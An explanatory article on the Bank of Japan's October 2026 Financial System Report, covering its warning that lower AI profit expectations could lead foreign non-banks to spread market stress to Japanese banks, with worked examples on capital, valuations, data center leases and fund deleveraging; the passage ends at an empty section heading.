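# The Bank of Japan's October 2026 warning on AI investment and cyberattacks

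## What the Bank of Japan said on October 23, 2026

The Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, publishes its Financial System Report every April and October to assess the stability of Japan's banks, markets and payment networks. The latest issue, *金融システムレポート（2026年10月号）* (2026), came out on October 23. In it, the Bank judged the financial system stable on the whole but warned that if investors come to expect less profit from AI investment, sales by foreign funds could amplify the shock and spread it to Japan's banks. It also warned that the threat from cyberattacks is growing.

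### A central bank and a regulator

The Bank of Japan sets short-term interest rates, aiming to keep inflation at 2%. It also issues banknotes and runs the network that banks use to settle payments with one another.

Financial stability is part of the same job because interest rate changes reach firms and households largely through banks. A rate cut does little good if banks have lost so much money that they have stopped lending. Banks that run short of cash in a panic also turn to the central bank for emergency loans, so the central bank has reason to look for trouble early. Under the law that governs it, the Bank is responsible for both controlling money to keep prices stable and ensuring smooth settlement between banks to help keep the financial system stable.

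One event can raise questions about both inflation and financial stability. In June 2026 the Bank lifted its policy rate to 1%, a 31-year high, according to Reuters' *BOJ says global AI demand could have sticky inflationary effect*. Bingler, Durrani and Poggi (2026) describe Japan's policy shift as "one of the most consequential monetary policy transitions in modern history". Higher rates restrain inflation, but they also change what banks earn on loans and what their bonds are worth. The AI boom also affects both. Deputy Governor Shinichi Uchida believes the boom has raised demand and asset prices, and that markets are at risk if profits fall short, according to The Straits Times' *Bank of Japan says AI boom may have eased financial conditions* (2026). The Bank counts AI demand among the forces that could push underlying inflation above its target.

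The Financial Services Agency (FSA), the regulator, is a government body that supervises banks under the banking laws and can order a bank to change how it runs its business. FSA (2026), a summary of its work on deposit-taking institutions, refers to "off-site monitoring and on-site inspections", which means studying data that banks send in and visiting the banks. The Bank of Japan also examines banks, but under contracts with the institutions that hold accounts with it, and it cannot take away a licence. The two bodies cooperate and look at some of the same risks. The seven topics in the FSA's *Publication of a Report on the Monitoring and Analysis of Deposit-Taking Financial* (2026) include the major banks' lending to overseas funds.

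The Financial System Report therefore contains no orders. It is meant to show banks, officials and investors where strain could build up across the financial system, which is hard to see from inside any single bank. For example, fifty banks may each hold a sensible amount of the same bond and still get into trouble if they all try to sell it in the same week.

### Capital, non-banks and hyperscalers

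A bank earns most of its money from the gap between the interest it charges and the interest it pays. Suppose a bank funds ¥100 of loans with ¥92 of deposits and ¥8 from its shareholders. If the loans pay 2% and the deposits cost 0.5%, the bank takes in ¥2.00, pays out ¥0.46 and keeps ¥1.54 before wages and other costs. If borrowers who owe ¥4 go bankrupt at the end of the year and repay nothing, the bank loses the year's ¥1.54 and another ¥2.46.

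That ¥2.46 comes out of the shareholders' ¥8, which is the bank's capital, and leaves ¥5.54. As long as some capital is left, the bank owns more than it owes and can repay its depositors. A loss of ¥10 would have used up all of its capital and left the bank owing more than it owned.

Regulators measure the cushion with the capital ratio, a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its assets weighted for risk. A loan to a company typically counts at or near its full value, while a Japanese government bond in yen counts as zero. If all the loans in the example count in full, the ratio falls from 8% to about 5.8%. An internationally active bank (a Japanese bank with overseas operations) must keep at least 4.5% in common equity tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital, which is mainly shares and retained profit. It must also keep a buffer of 2.5%. The example bank would still meet the minimum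 but would have used part of its buffer. Domestic banks must keep at least 4% under a Japanese rule.

Banks also lose money on securities when interest rates rise, even if every borrower pays. A ten-year bond that cost ¥100 and pays 1% a year is worth about ¥91 once new bonds pay 2%. In Japan, rising rates have begun to widen the gap between lending and funding rates, mainly at the major banks, and have increased paper losses on yen bonds at regional lenders that hold many of them.

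A non-bank, which official texts call a non-bank financial intermediary (NBFI), is a financial institution that invests or lends without taking deposits. Non-banks include hedge funds, private equity funds and private credit funds. Private credit funds lend to companies in place of banks, and their loans do not trade on public markets. Central banks care about non-banks because losses can force them to sell into a falling market. For example, a hedge fund with ¥100 from investors might borrow another ¥100 and buy ¥200 of shares. If prices fall by 20%, the shares are worth ¥160, the debt is still ¥100, and the investors' stake shrinks to ¥60. If the fund wants its debt to be no larger than that stake, it has to sell ¥40 of shares to repay debt.

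Hyperscalers are the few very large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that build and run data centers worldwide. They used to pay for data centers with their own cash, but more recently they have also issued bonds and signed long leases on centers that other companies own. Such a lease can involve several lenders. A developer might borrow from a private credit fund to construct the building, and the fund might have borrowed from a bank in Tokyo. The developer and the fund would then both rely on the hyperscaler's rent to repay their loans, so the Japanese bank would depend on AI revenue without having lent to an AI company.

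### The findings

The Bank's main judgement was that the financial system is "maintaining stability on the whole" (全体として安定性を維持している), as quoted by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026) in *日銀「金融システムは安定」、株価など3指標が過熱示す「赤」 AI投資の調整も試算*. The Bank found that lending works smoothly, as companies want more credit and banks are willing to provide it. It also saw no broad excess. Of the 14 indicators it checks for overheating, 11 were near their trends, and the three well above trend all concerned shares.

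After the reassurance, the Bank wrote that uncertainty "remains high" (引き続き高い) over the situation in the Middle East, the profitability and financing of AI-related investment, and the behavior of foreign non-banks. It said these needed to be watched "carefully" (丁寧にみていく必要がある) because they could affect the financial system through various channels.

The Middle East affects banks mainly through energy. Companies have avoided large-scale disruption by finding other suppliers, but more expensive fuel and materials are cutting into profits, especially at small firms. The Bank calculated that if the oil price doubled, the share of small firms with a higher risk of default would be limited overall, though some firms for which oil is a large part of costs would fare worse.

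The Bank considered whether AI data centers will earn enough together with who has lent the money for them, two questions that investors often treat separately. EconoTimes' *BOJ Reports ¥126 Trillion in Japanese Banks’ Loans and Investments* (2026) paraphrases the Bank as warning that lower expectations for AI profitability could lead foreign non-banks to rebalance their portfolios, "intensifying market shocks and transmitting stress to Japan". Japanese banks' ties to foreign non-banks, through which the stress would spread, have grown for 18 years, and the banks now have ¥126 trillion in these institutions. 春夏冬 also reports a more direct route. Japanese shares have risen as the profit outlook has improved for makers of electrical goods, precision equipment, metals and machinery, which benefit from AI demand. If the hyperscalers' revenue does not grow in line with their spending, those shares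 could also come under pressure, and Japanese banks own many shares.

The press paid far less attention to the cyber warning, and EconoTimes omitted it. A cyberattack can threaten financial stability because banks depend so heavily on one another. At a press conference on April 24, 2026, the minister argued that finance is "highly interconnected and operates in real time", so an attack could quickly hit markets and confidence, according to the translation in FSA (2026). A meeting that day was intended to give the financial industry, the government and the Bank of Japan a common understanding of the danger.

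A month later, the FSA explicitly tied that danger to AI. It wrote in a May 22 letter to financial firms, *Request Regarding Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026), that the use of AI in cyberattacks is "accelerating both the speed and scale of such attacks". The FSA singles out "frontier AI", the most capable models available at a given time, because it expects them to make software weaknesses much easier to find and to repair. These statements come from the FSA rather than the Bank's report.

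Only part of the document concerns AI. The Bank also found that loans with terms of more than 35 years now make up over half of new mortgage lending at regional banks, and it asked lenders to explain these loans fully to borrowers. It cautioned that customers attracted by high deposit rates may withdraw their money just as easily. It also said that companies may gradually borrow less as the population shrinks, which would weaken banks' earnings and could tempt some banks into riskier investments.

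The report generally uses information up to the end of September 2026, more than three weeks before its release. Some of its figures are older, such as the ¥126 trillion total, which is for June.

### Forecast, warning and simulation

The Bank made several kinds of statements about AI, and each kind needs different evidence to support it. The Bank did not predict that AI investment would disappoint.

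| What the Bank stated | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| The system is stable and lending works smoothly | Judgement of conditions up to the end of September 2026 |
| Uncertainty over AI profits and financing remains high | Judgement about how little anyone knows |
| If AI profit expectations fall, sales by non-banks could carry the shock to Japan | Conditional warning |
| On the path that markets expect, banks keep a certain level of capital through fiscal 2028 | Projection that rests on market forecasts |
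| If US shares end up about 50% below that path, capital still exceeds the required minimum | Simulation |

The last two rows come from the macro stress test, which calculates how far bank capital would fall if the economy and markets worsened in a specified way. The 50% fall is an assumption the Bank put into the test, not a result or a forecast. The test's result is the finding on capital, which holds only for shocks of the kind and size that the Bank chose.

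Headlines blurred these distinctions. The headline of the Korean newspaper Edaily's *AI수익성 붕괴 시 日 금융시장 전이”…BOJ, 해외펀드 자금에 경고등* (2026) begins, roughly, "if AI profitability collapses, it spreads to Japan's financial markets". It keeps the "if" but drops the Bank's "could", and it turns a fall in expectations into a collapse in profits. Share prices can drop sharply while AI companies go on making money, because investors had expected more. Edaily's summary is closer to the Bank's position: if AI investment earns less than hoped, asset sales by foreign funds could enlarge the shock and spread it to Japan. The headline in 春夏冬 lists the stability judgement, the three red indicators and the AI simulation side by side, so a hurried reader could take all three for observations of the same kind.

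### The two issues before

The Bank's overall judgement of the financial system has barely changed in a year. investingLive's *Japan's financial system has overall been maintaining stability, says BOJ* (2025) noted that the October 2025 judgement was the same as the previous April's, and the April 2026 issue again described the system as "maintaining stability on the whole". The risks the Bank lists have changed more. Inoue's *BOJ's FSR Remains Alert To Broad Risks* reports that in October 2025 these were economic policy in each jurisdiction, geopolitical risks and global financial markets, with the shrinking population as the long-run concern. By April 2026 the Middle East was the leading concern. TMGM's *BoJ*, a list of that issue's key findings, is largely about oil prices and the companies they could push into default. Makiko Yamazaki of Reuters reported that the Bank also flagged hedge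 funds, private equity and private credit in April, and warned that stress among non-banks "could more easily spill over to banking sectors across multiple jurisdictions". Lending to foreign funds was then only about 9% of major Japanese banks' overseas loans. In October 2026 the Bank kept both concerns and listed AI investment alongside them. Its April stress test had already included a fall in AI profit expectations; in October it refined that shock and added the sales by non-banks that could make it worse.

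## Market indicators and company accounts: are AI profit expectations too high?

The Bank's AI warning depends on investors lowering the profits they expect from AI companies. The more those expectations exceed what the companies can earn, the more likely investors are to lower them, and the more damage that would do. Nobody can observe expectations directly, so the evidence has to come from share prices, profit forecasts and company accounts.

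### How the heat map works

The Bank tracks 14 indicators of financial activity in Japan, including measures of lending and asset prices. For each one, it estimates a trend and sets thresholds above and below that trend. An indicator is red above the upper threshold, blue below the lower one, and green in between. The Bank calls the resulting grid of colors a heat map.

In a hypothetical example, a share index has a trend of 100 and thresholds of 85 and 115, so a reading of 120 is red. If the index stays at 120 while the trend rises to 108 and the upper threshold to 124, the color turns green even though prices haven't fallen. The color shows only how far the index is from its trend, so it can't be used to determine whether prices are justified.

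The Bank introduced the first version, with ten indicators, in 2012. Four Bank economists rebuilt it in *New Financial Activity Indexes* (Ito, Kitamura and colleagues, 2014). They sorted candidate indicators into 14 categories and picked the most useful one in each. They judged each candidate by whether it would have detected the overheating of Japan's late-1980s bubble and by how well it limited forecasting errors (broadly, false alarms and missed crises). They also tested different ways of drawing the trends and thresholds. Of the ten old indicators, they dropped two, kept one unchanged and revised seven. They also added six new ones.

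The economists chose indicators that would have detected a bubble that began in Japan, so a mostly green map is good evidence that Japanese lenders and borrowers are not repeating the bubble of the 1980s. But the largest AI investors are American companies, and the map is weak evidence about whether their data centers will earn back their cost.

### Three red indicators, all about shares

春夏冬 reports that 11 indicators were green in October 2026 and three were red: share prices, the proportion of shares in institutional investors' securities holdings, and the ratio of margin buying to margin selling.

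Institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, invest other people's money. The more of it they hold in shares, the more they lose when the market falls. But the proportion held in shares can rise even if they buy none. If a fund has ¥50 in shares and ¥50 in bonds, and share prices rise by 30% while bond prices don't change, shares go from 50% of the fund to about 57% (¥65 of ¥115). The second red indicator may therefore partly reflect the same rise in share prices as the first.

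Margin buyers borrow money from a broker to buy shares. Margin sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. A high ratio of margin buying to margin selling means that investors who borrow are mostly betting that prices will rise. Many of them would have to sell if prices fell, because a broker asks for more cash once losses reduce a buyer's own stake, and sells the shares if the buyer doesn't provide it.

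The third indicator, the margin ratio, is newly red in the October map. It had last been red in mid-2024, while the other two were already red in April. On August 5, 2024, the Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, fell by more than 12%, then regained much of the loss the next day. That episode shows how fast a market can turn, but one case is not enough to make the ratio a reliable warning sign.

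A red signal on the Bank's map has been a poor guide to when prices will fall. Leika Kihara of Reuters reported that the map showed red for shares in October 2025, and a year later the Bank still found share prices above trend. MNI, a financial news service, reported that the ratio of real estate loans to GDP had earlier turned red for the first time since the end of 1990. The Bank did not conclude that there was a property bubble. In October 2026 no property indicator was red, and property prices were still rising.

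The Bank also combines the 14 indicators into one number, the financial gap, which is positive when overall financial activity is above trend. The gap has been positive and has lately widened somewhat, mainly because of prices. A positive gap can come from a few very high readings or many mildly high ones, and the indicators' colors help show which. In the late 1980s many indicators were red at once, which the Bank says is not the case in Japan now.

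The difference matters to banks because it affects who takes the loss. In the 1980s Japanese companies borrowed heavily against land, and when land prices fell, the banks were left with loans that borrowers could not repay. An investor who buys shares with savings takes the first loss if their price falls. In October 2026 the Bank did not find property prices out of line with rents, although prices were rising faster in the three largest urban areas, especially around Tokyo. But Japanese banks also own shares, so they would lose money directly in a market fall even if every borrower kept paying.

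### An ordinary price for an extraordinary forecast

Share prices above trend are not necessarily too high, because shares should be worth more if companies are going to earn more. Investors check this with the price-earnings ratio, which is the price of a share divided by the yearly profit per share. The Bank used the profit that analysts expect rather than past profit. At the end of September 2026, this ratio for Japanese shares was roughly at its average since 2008.

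This is the best evidence in the Bank's report against a share bubble in Japan. The test is also fairly strict, because the comparison period leaves out the late 1980s, when investors paid far more for each yen of profit. But the ratio was ordinary because expected profits had risen along with prices, so this evidence is only as reliable as the profit forecasts.

The table uses invented numbers for a share that costs ¥2,000, which is 16 times the ¥125 profit per share that analysts expect. It shows what happens if forecasts fall by 30%, if investors become willing to pay only 13 times expected profit, and if both happen together.

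| Case | Expected profit | Ratio | Price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ¥125 | 16 | ¥2,000 | |
| Forecast falls 30% | ¥87.5 | 16 | ¥1,400 | −30% |
| Ratio falls to 13 | ¥125 | 13 | ¥1,625 | −19% |
| Both | ¥87.5 | 13 | ¥1,138 | −43% |

The two falls often come together because investors pay more for profits that they expect to keep growing. News that AI earns less than hoped would lower both next year's profit forecast and the growth that investors expect after that. The 43% fall in the example is close to the fall of about 40% in Japanese shares that the Bank assumed in its stress test. In a real market, though, analysts tend to cut their forecasts after prices have dropped, so the ratio can make shares look cheap for a few months just when the forecasts are least reliable.

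Higher interest rates also make this ratio less reassuring. A share priced at 16 times annual profit earns 6.25% of its price each year. If a safe bond pays 0.5%, the shareholder gets an extra 5.75 percentage points for taking the risk. If the bond pays 2.5%, the extra is only 3.75 points. For much of the period since 2008, Japanese government bonds paid almost nothing. The Bank raised its policy rate in June 2026 and again in September, so shareholders now get a smaller extra return at the same ratio than they did for most of that period.

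US shares are more expensive on the same kind of measure. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, the November stability report from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that rising profit forecasts had lowered the ratio of price to expected profit over the past year. Even so, the ratio of price to earnings for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, remained above its historical median. The extra return that investors demanded for holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range. Better forecasts have made shares look less expensive in both countries, but US share prices leave less room for profits to fall short of those forecasts.

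### Why a data center in the US matters to a cable maker in Japan

The four industries whose profit forecasts have lifted Japanese shares supply much of what goes into AI hardware and the factories that make it. Electrical goods companies make electronic components and chip-testing equipment, and precision companies make optical and measuring instruments. Non-ferrous metals companies include producers of copper wire and optical fiber, which data centers use in large quantities. Machinery companies build tools for cutting and polishing chips, and also cooling and power equipment.

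If US hyperscalers earned too little on their data centers, they would order fewer. Chip makers would then put off new factories, and Japanese suppliers would lose orders from both hyperscalers and chip makers. Share prices would probably fall well before orders did, as analysts worked out the consequences.

Equipment suppliers' sales depend on how much AI capacity their customers add each year, not on the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hyperscaler has 100 units of computing capacity and buys 40 more this year and 20 more next year. Its capacity rises to 140 and then 160, and its AI revenue may well rise in both years, but its orders halve in the second. A Japanese manufacturer could therefore see profits fall while the AI business was still growing.

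Japan shares this exposure with its neighbors. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, warned that Asian share markets are heavily concentrated in AI stocks and move closely with US shares, according to 三立新聞網's *AI泡沫海嘯 東協加三示警「3國股市」首當其衝* (2026). Investors who hold Korean and Japanese technology shares alongside American ones may therefore get little diversification. AMRO also expects weak AI demand to hurt the region's exports.

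### Demand first, productivity later

On October 5, 2026, eighteen days before the Bank published its report, Deputy Governor Shinichi Uchida gave a speech on the AI boom's effect on the economy. The Straits Times quotes him as calling the boom "a big positive demand shock". A demand shock is a sudden change in how much people and companies want to buy, and in this case companies all over the world want chips, power equipment and buildings at the same time.

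Uchida also expects AI to raise productivity, which would let the economy supply more, but he thinks "the demand side has come first". He tentatively judged that the boom had made financial conditions easier on balance. Higher share prices make it easier for companies to raise money and encourage shareholders to spend, but AI companies have issued so many bonds that they have pushed up long-term interest rates. He added that "there is a risk of correction if profits do not follow", a qualification the Bank would include in its October warning.

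The Bank had described the same order of events in the full version of its summer outlook report. It argued that AI should raise productivity and hold prices down over the medium to long term, as workers and firms adapt. In the short term, it expected the inflationary effects of "an AI-driven investment boom" to outweigh those gains, according to Reuters.

If spending on construction comes first, most of the AI profits that Japanese suppliers are earning today come from the building of data centers, not yet from their use. A cable maker's excellent results show that hyperscalers are buying cable, but whether those purchases were justified will become clear only later, from how much the hyperscalers' customers are willing to pay.

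A central bank also can't easily tell which kind of boom it is looking at. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argues that AI "blurs cyclical signals" because it affects demand and supply together. The heat map likewise shows share prices above the old trend as red even if AI permanently raises what companies can earn, in which case those prices are the start of a new trend rather than a warning.

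### Reading the accounts

Company accounts contain guesses about the future, as share prices do, though they should be more reliable. When a hyperscaler builds a data center, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the equipment, rather than subtracting it all from that year's profit. The yearly charge is called depreciation.

Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips it expects to use for five years and $40 billion on buildings it expects to use for twenty. Depreciation is then $12 billion a year for the chips and $2 billion for the buildings. With another $6 billion a year for electricity and staff, the company needs $20 billion of annual revenue to break even. To earn 10% a year on the $100 billion it spent, it needs about $30 billion. But if better chips make the old ones obsolete after three years, chip depreciation rises to $20 billion a year and break-even revenue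 to $28 billion. These numbers are invented, but every hyperscaler has to estimate how long its chips will last, and its reported profit depends on that estimate.

While the company is building, it spends cash much faster than it records the expense. In this example, it pays $100 billion at the start but records a charge of $14 billion a year, so cash is a useful check on profit. According to 樊, the Fed found that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, "at least until this year". Borrowing linked to advanced computing grew quickly in 2026 and had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for all of 2023.

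The hyperscalers could be borrowing on that scale because they have more orders than they can fill and want to build faster, or because their data centers earn less than planned and they are short of cash. Either way, their own income no longer covers everything they want to build, so lenders as well as shareholders would now lose money on bad investments.

Revenue from renting out computing power is an imperfect test of demand, because some of the customers are AI developers spending investors' money. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer gets real computers, but no one outside the two companies has paid for anything. Analysts call this circular financing. It makes true demand "hard to gauge", according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability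 Review* (November 2026). The ECB also judges that current share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

The Fed described a variant in which makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, often guarantee the chips' future value. This helps AI companies borrow against the chips and buy more of them, but the manufacturer keeps part of the risk after recording the sale. If demand dropped and used GPUs became cheap, the manufacturer would sell fewer new chips while also having to pay out on its guarantees.

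### The case for the investment and the case against

One argument for the investment is that hyperscalers can wait years for a data center to earn a return, because they have large profits from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. AI developers mostly lack such businesses, but part of their spending goes into future models, and they could cut that back if they had to. Another argument is the productivity gain from AI, which *AI and the global economy* calls "potentially large".

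Skeptics reply that waiting is expensive because chips go out of date. If customers arrive late, a hyperscaler may have to replace its chips before they have paid for themselves. A developer that cut back on future models might soon lose its customers to one that did not. The bulletin also describes the productivity gain as uncertain and uneven across sectors and countries. Even a large gain could go to people other than the investors. If several companies offer equally good AI, competition drives down the price, and the benefit goes to the firms and households that use it.

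Total spending and borrowing do not show which of the two is correct. They measure how much companies are betting on AI, not whether customers will pay enough to cover the bet. One worry that market participants raised in a Fed survey was that slower profit growth in the AI industry could set off a broad market fall, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* (2026).

### AI shares after the report

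AI shares fell sharply within about three weeks of the Bank's warning, but company accounts were not the cause. 이 (2026) reported on November 15, in *연준, AI발 금융위험 경고… 엔비디아 실적이 분수령*, that Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, and that shares of AI companies and other large technology firms had dropped. The headline described Nvidia's results as the next turning point for the market.

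The departure of one executive does not change how much a hospital or a law firm will pay for AI, yet it moved a whole group of shares. This suggests that their prices depended heavily on confidence in a small number of companies. The Bank's heat map and price-earnings ratio describe the end of September, and the Fed questioned its respondents in September and October, so neither reflects the trouble at Nvidia. In November, the ECB acknowledged "recent volatility" but still found that optimism about AI had supported markets and investment during the year. The Bank's next heat map is due in April 2027.

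## Balance-sheet data: how an AI shock could reach Japan's banks

Whether a fall in AI shares would cost Japanese banks money depends on who has borrowed to pay for the AI boom, who has lent to them, and who would have to sell. The evidence comes from balance sheets, which list what an institution owns and owes. They involve less guesswork than profit forecasts because they record loans already made. But banks and regulators classify loans by country, industry and type of borrower, and have no separate category for AI.

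### From cash to debt

According to 春夏冬, private funds and other foreign non-banks are supplying a growing share of the money as hyperscalers turn from their own cash to bonds and leases. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, describes the change as one "from cash flows to debt".

A hyperscaler owes its bondholders money whether or not a particular data center earns anything, so they will be repaid as long as the company as a whole can pay. Under a lease, by contrast, it owes rent only until the lease ends. After that, whoever financed the building depends on the hyperscaler renewing the lease or on finding another tenant.

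### One leased data center

In this invented example, a developer builds a data center for $1 billion and leases it to a hyperscaler for five years. The developer puts in $200 million and borrows $800 million from a private credit fund at 8%. The fund gets $500 million of that from its investors and borrows the other $300 million from a bank in Tokyo at 6%.

The rent comes to $90 million a year after running costs. The developer pays the fund $64 million in interest and keeps $26 million. The fund pays the bank $18 million and has $46 million left for its investors, a return of 9.2%. Without the bank's money, the investors would have earned 8%, which is why funds borrow.

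The $800 million falls due after five years. The developer planned to repay it with a new loan, which is easy to get if the hyperscaler renews the lease. But suppose the hyperscaler leaves because it has more computing capacity than customers, and other possible tenants have the same problem. The developer then has to sell. Leaving aside the rent and interest already paid, the losses depend on the sale price:

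| Sale price | Developer loses | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million | $200 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $450 million | $200 million | $350 million | Nothing |
| $250 million | $200 million | $500 million | $50 million |

The bank loses money only if the building sells for less than 30% of its cost. A bank that lends directly to the developer has less protection against a fall in the building's value. If the Tokyo bank had provided $300 million of the developer's loan alongside the fund, on equal terms, it would lose about $131 million at a sale price of $450 million.

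The hyperscaler loses nothing on the data center at any of these prices. If it had built the center with its own cash, its shareholders would have taken the whole loss.

A real fund holds many loans, so one empty building would rarely endanger its bank. That protection is weaker if the fund's other borrowers depend on the same few hyperscalers.

### ¥126 trillion out, ¥408 trillion in

In June 2026, Japanese banks and other domestic institutions had ¥126 trillion at stake in loans to and investments in foreign non-banks, almost 16 times the ¥8 trillion they had in March 2008. Foreign funds also have more Japanese assets that they could sell. Their holdings of Japanese shares and bonds rose from ¥111 trillion to ¥408 trillion over the same period.

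Neither total measures exposure to AI. A loan to a fund that owns nursing homes counts toward the ¥126 trillion just as a loan to a fund that finances data centers does. The ¥408 trillion includes both government bonds that a fund may keep for years and chip shares that a hedge fund may sell at short notice.

Prices also account for part of the growth. The value of foreigners' holdings goes up when Japanese shares rise, even if they buy no more. A weaker yen raises the yen value of a dollar loan. But the weaker yen can't explain most of the rise in Japanese lending and investment. If the whole ¥126 trillion were in dollars, and the dollar had gained 50% against the yen since 2008, the total without that gain would be ¥84 trillion, still more than ten times the starting figure.

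Kazushige Kamiyama, an executive director of the Bank, said in a May 2026 speech that non-banks hold about 30% of Japan's financial assets, compared with 50% worldwide (Kihara, *BOJ warns of financial system risks from investment fund activity*, 2026). This smaller share gives Japan limited protection if the trouble starts in foreign funds. The Bank thinks growing ties in both directions may have made Japan more sensitive to global markets and to those funds' actions.

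### Losses on loans

The FSA's *預金取扱等金融機関モニタリング・分析レポート* (2026), its July report on deposit-taking institutions, breaks down the lending of four large banking groups (MUFG, SMFG, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui Trust) to overseas private funds. This lending has grown in recent years, and in March 2025 the Americas accounted for 68% of it. Regional lenders do very little of this lending.

A large share is subscription finance. Investors promise money to a private fund and hand it over only when the fund asks. The bank lends against those promises, so it gets repaid if the investors pay, even if the fund's data centers are empty. The main danger is that investors who have lost heavily elsewhere can't keep their promises. Banks therefore give each investor a credit rating and check how many of their loans depend on the same investors.

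Other loans depend more directly on what a fund owns. In NAV finance, the bank bases its lending limit on the fund's net asset value, which is the value of its investments minus its debts. Banks also lend to private credit funds against the loans those funds have made, mostly to small and mid-sized companies. If such a fund holds AI assets, disappointing AI profits would reduce the value of the assets backing the bank's loan.

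Private credit funds could also suffer if AI succeeds. Software companies are among their biggest borrowers, and some investors doubt that these companies' business models will last. Market participants told the FSA that investors had asked for their money back because of this doubt and bankruptcies among companies linked to private credit. Yamazaki also reported in April that small investors in US funds were worried about disruption from AI. A fund that lends to both software companies and data centers could lose money on its software loans if AI does well and on its data center loans if AI does badly.

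Losses on private loans take time to appear because the loans have no daily market price. The FSA notes that private assets are slower than listed ones to reflect changing conditions. Some banks therefore watch for earlier signs, such as how heavily funds are drawing on their credit lines, or indexes of traded loans to risky companies.

### The banks' own shares and bonds

A market fall immediately lowers the value of the securities that banks own. The FSA found that by March 2026, rising interest rates had increased the major banks' paper losses on Japanese bonds, but their gains on shares were large enough to leave them with an overall paper gain. A drop in share prices would shrink the gains on shares without reducing the bond losses. Among smaller lenders, 51 of 97 regional banks and 359 of 397 cooperative lenders already had an overall paper loss on their securities.

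Japanese banks have been selling shares in domestic companies that they held to strengthen business ties. Their holdings of foreign shares have grown, helped by a strong US market, so part of their risk has moved to the market where the hyperscalers are listed. Shares are still a limited part of the securities the banks own.

Paper gains and losses count in an internationally active bank's capital ratio, so a market fall lowers the ratio even if the bank sells nothing. Domestic banks' ratios exclude them and are therefore steadier, but a domestic bank that has to sell still takes the loss.

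In an ordinary slump, interest rates fall and gains on bonds offset some of the losses on shares. Uchida said in a speech reported by The Straits Times that heavy borrowing by AI companies has been pushing up long-term rates, so the end of an AI boom could even help bondholders. The Bank's stress test uses a more dangerous case, in which an oil shock raises interest rates while AI shares are falling.

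### Why funds sell at bad prices

A fund that has borrowed often can't wait for prices to recover. The hedge fund in the earlier example, which had to sell ¥40 of shares after a 20% fall, is left with ¥120 of shares and ¥60 of debt. If other funds also sell and the price drops another 5%, its shares are worth ¥114 and its investors' stake is ¥54, so it has to sell ¥6 more to keep its debt no larger than that stake. This selling can push prices lower than the original bad news would justify, which is what the Bank means when it warns that funds could amplify a shock.

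Withdrawals can force a fund to sell assets even if it has no debt. Suppose a fund has ¥60 in private loans and ¥40 in Japanese government bonds, and its investors ask for ¥20 back. Few buyers would pay a fair price for the private loans at short notice, so the fund sells half its bonds. If many funds do this, Japanese bond prices fall even though nothing has gone wrong in Japan.

Some private credit funds try to prevent this by accepting withdrawal requests only at set times and up to a cap. Some funds recently received more requests than the cap allowed and restricted withdrawals. Market participants told the FSA that large investors were calm about this, because the caps and cash reserves let the funds keep assets that may pay off later.

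But an investor who can't get money out of a private credit fund because of a cap may still need cash, and may sell listed shares or government bonds to raise it. The fund may also draw on its credit line at a bank, which would then be lending more just as the fund became riskier.

### Selling in Tokyo to cover losses elsewhere

Even foreign funds that owe Japanese banks nothing can hurt them by selling shares and bonds that the banks also hold. Hedge funds that invest in shares worldwide now hold a larger proportion of AI stocks, so they would have losses to cover if those stocks fell.

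The Bank warned in April 2026 that foreign hedge funds had greatly expanded their activity in Japanese government bonds. If these funds cut their positions around the world at the same time, trading in Japan could become more difficult, according to Hedgeweek's *BOJ warns hedge fund unwinds could transmit global stress*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Foreign investors do about 60% of the trading in these bonds and almost 80% in bond futures, contracts to buy or sell bonds later at an agreed price.

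The Bank also found that hedge funds appear to be doing more arbitrage. In a typical trade, a fund buys a bond and sells a futures contract on it when the two prices drift apart. The gap might be worth only 0.1% of the bond's price, but a fund that borrows ¥95 of every ¥100 it invests would earn 2% on its own money. If its lenders then demand that it put up ¥10 of every ¥100 instead of ¥5, it has to sell half its bonds or find more cash. This can happen even if the trade has lost nothing, because lenders tend to become more cautious after losses in other markets.

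The 60% figure measures foreigners' share of trading, which can differ from their share of ownership. A fund that buys a bond in the morning and sells it in the afternoon adds to trading but owns nothing by the evening. The figure therefore shows how much the market relies on foreigners to keep trading, but not how many bonds they could sell. If they withdrew, even modest sales might push prices down, which would increase paper losses at the regional lenders that hold many yen bonds.

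In his May speech, Kamiyama also warned that a sudden shift of money by global hedge funds "could exacerbate price volatility in bond and stock markets", though he credited the funds with supplying risk capital and helping companies restructure. He argued that outside shocks could spread "instantaneously" to domestic markets as Japanese institutions lend more to foreign funds, Kihara reported. That is plausible for shares and government bonds, which trade every day. Losses on private loans would probably come later, so a bank could get through the first week of a crash before most of its bad loans appeared.

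### More expensive dollars

Japanese banks collect most of their deposits in yen, so they need other sources of dollars for their lending abroad. They take deposits overseas, issue dollar bonds, or swap yen for dollars for a fixed period. A bank that pays 4.5% for dollars and lends them at 5.5% earns $1 a year on each $100. If its funding cost rises by half a percentage point and the loan rate stays the same, it earns half as much, even if every borrower keeps paying. Internationally active banks do the most lending abroad, so they would lose the most income this way.

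Non-banks do half of the daily trading in foreign exchange, twice their share 25 years ago, according to the IMF article *Growth of Nonbanks Is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025). In a crisis, funds that needed dollars to cover losses could compete with Japanese banks for them and push up the price.

### A small share that is growing

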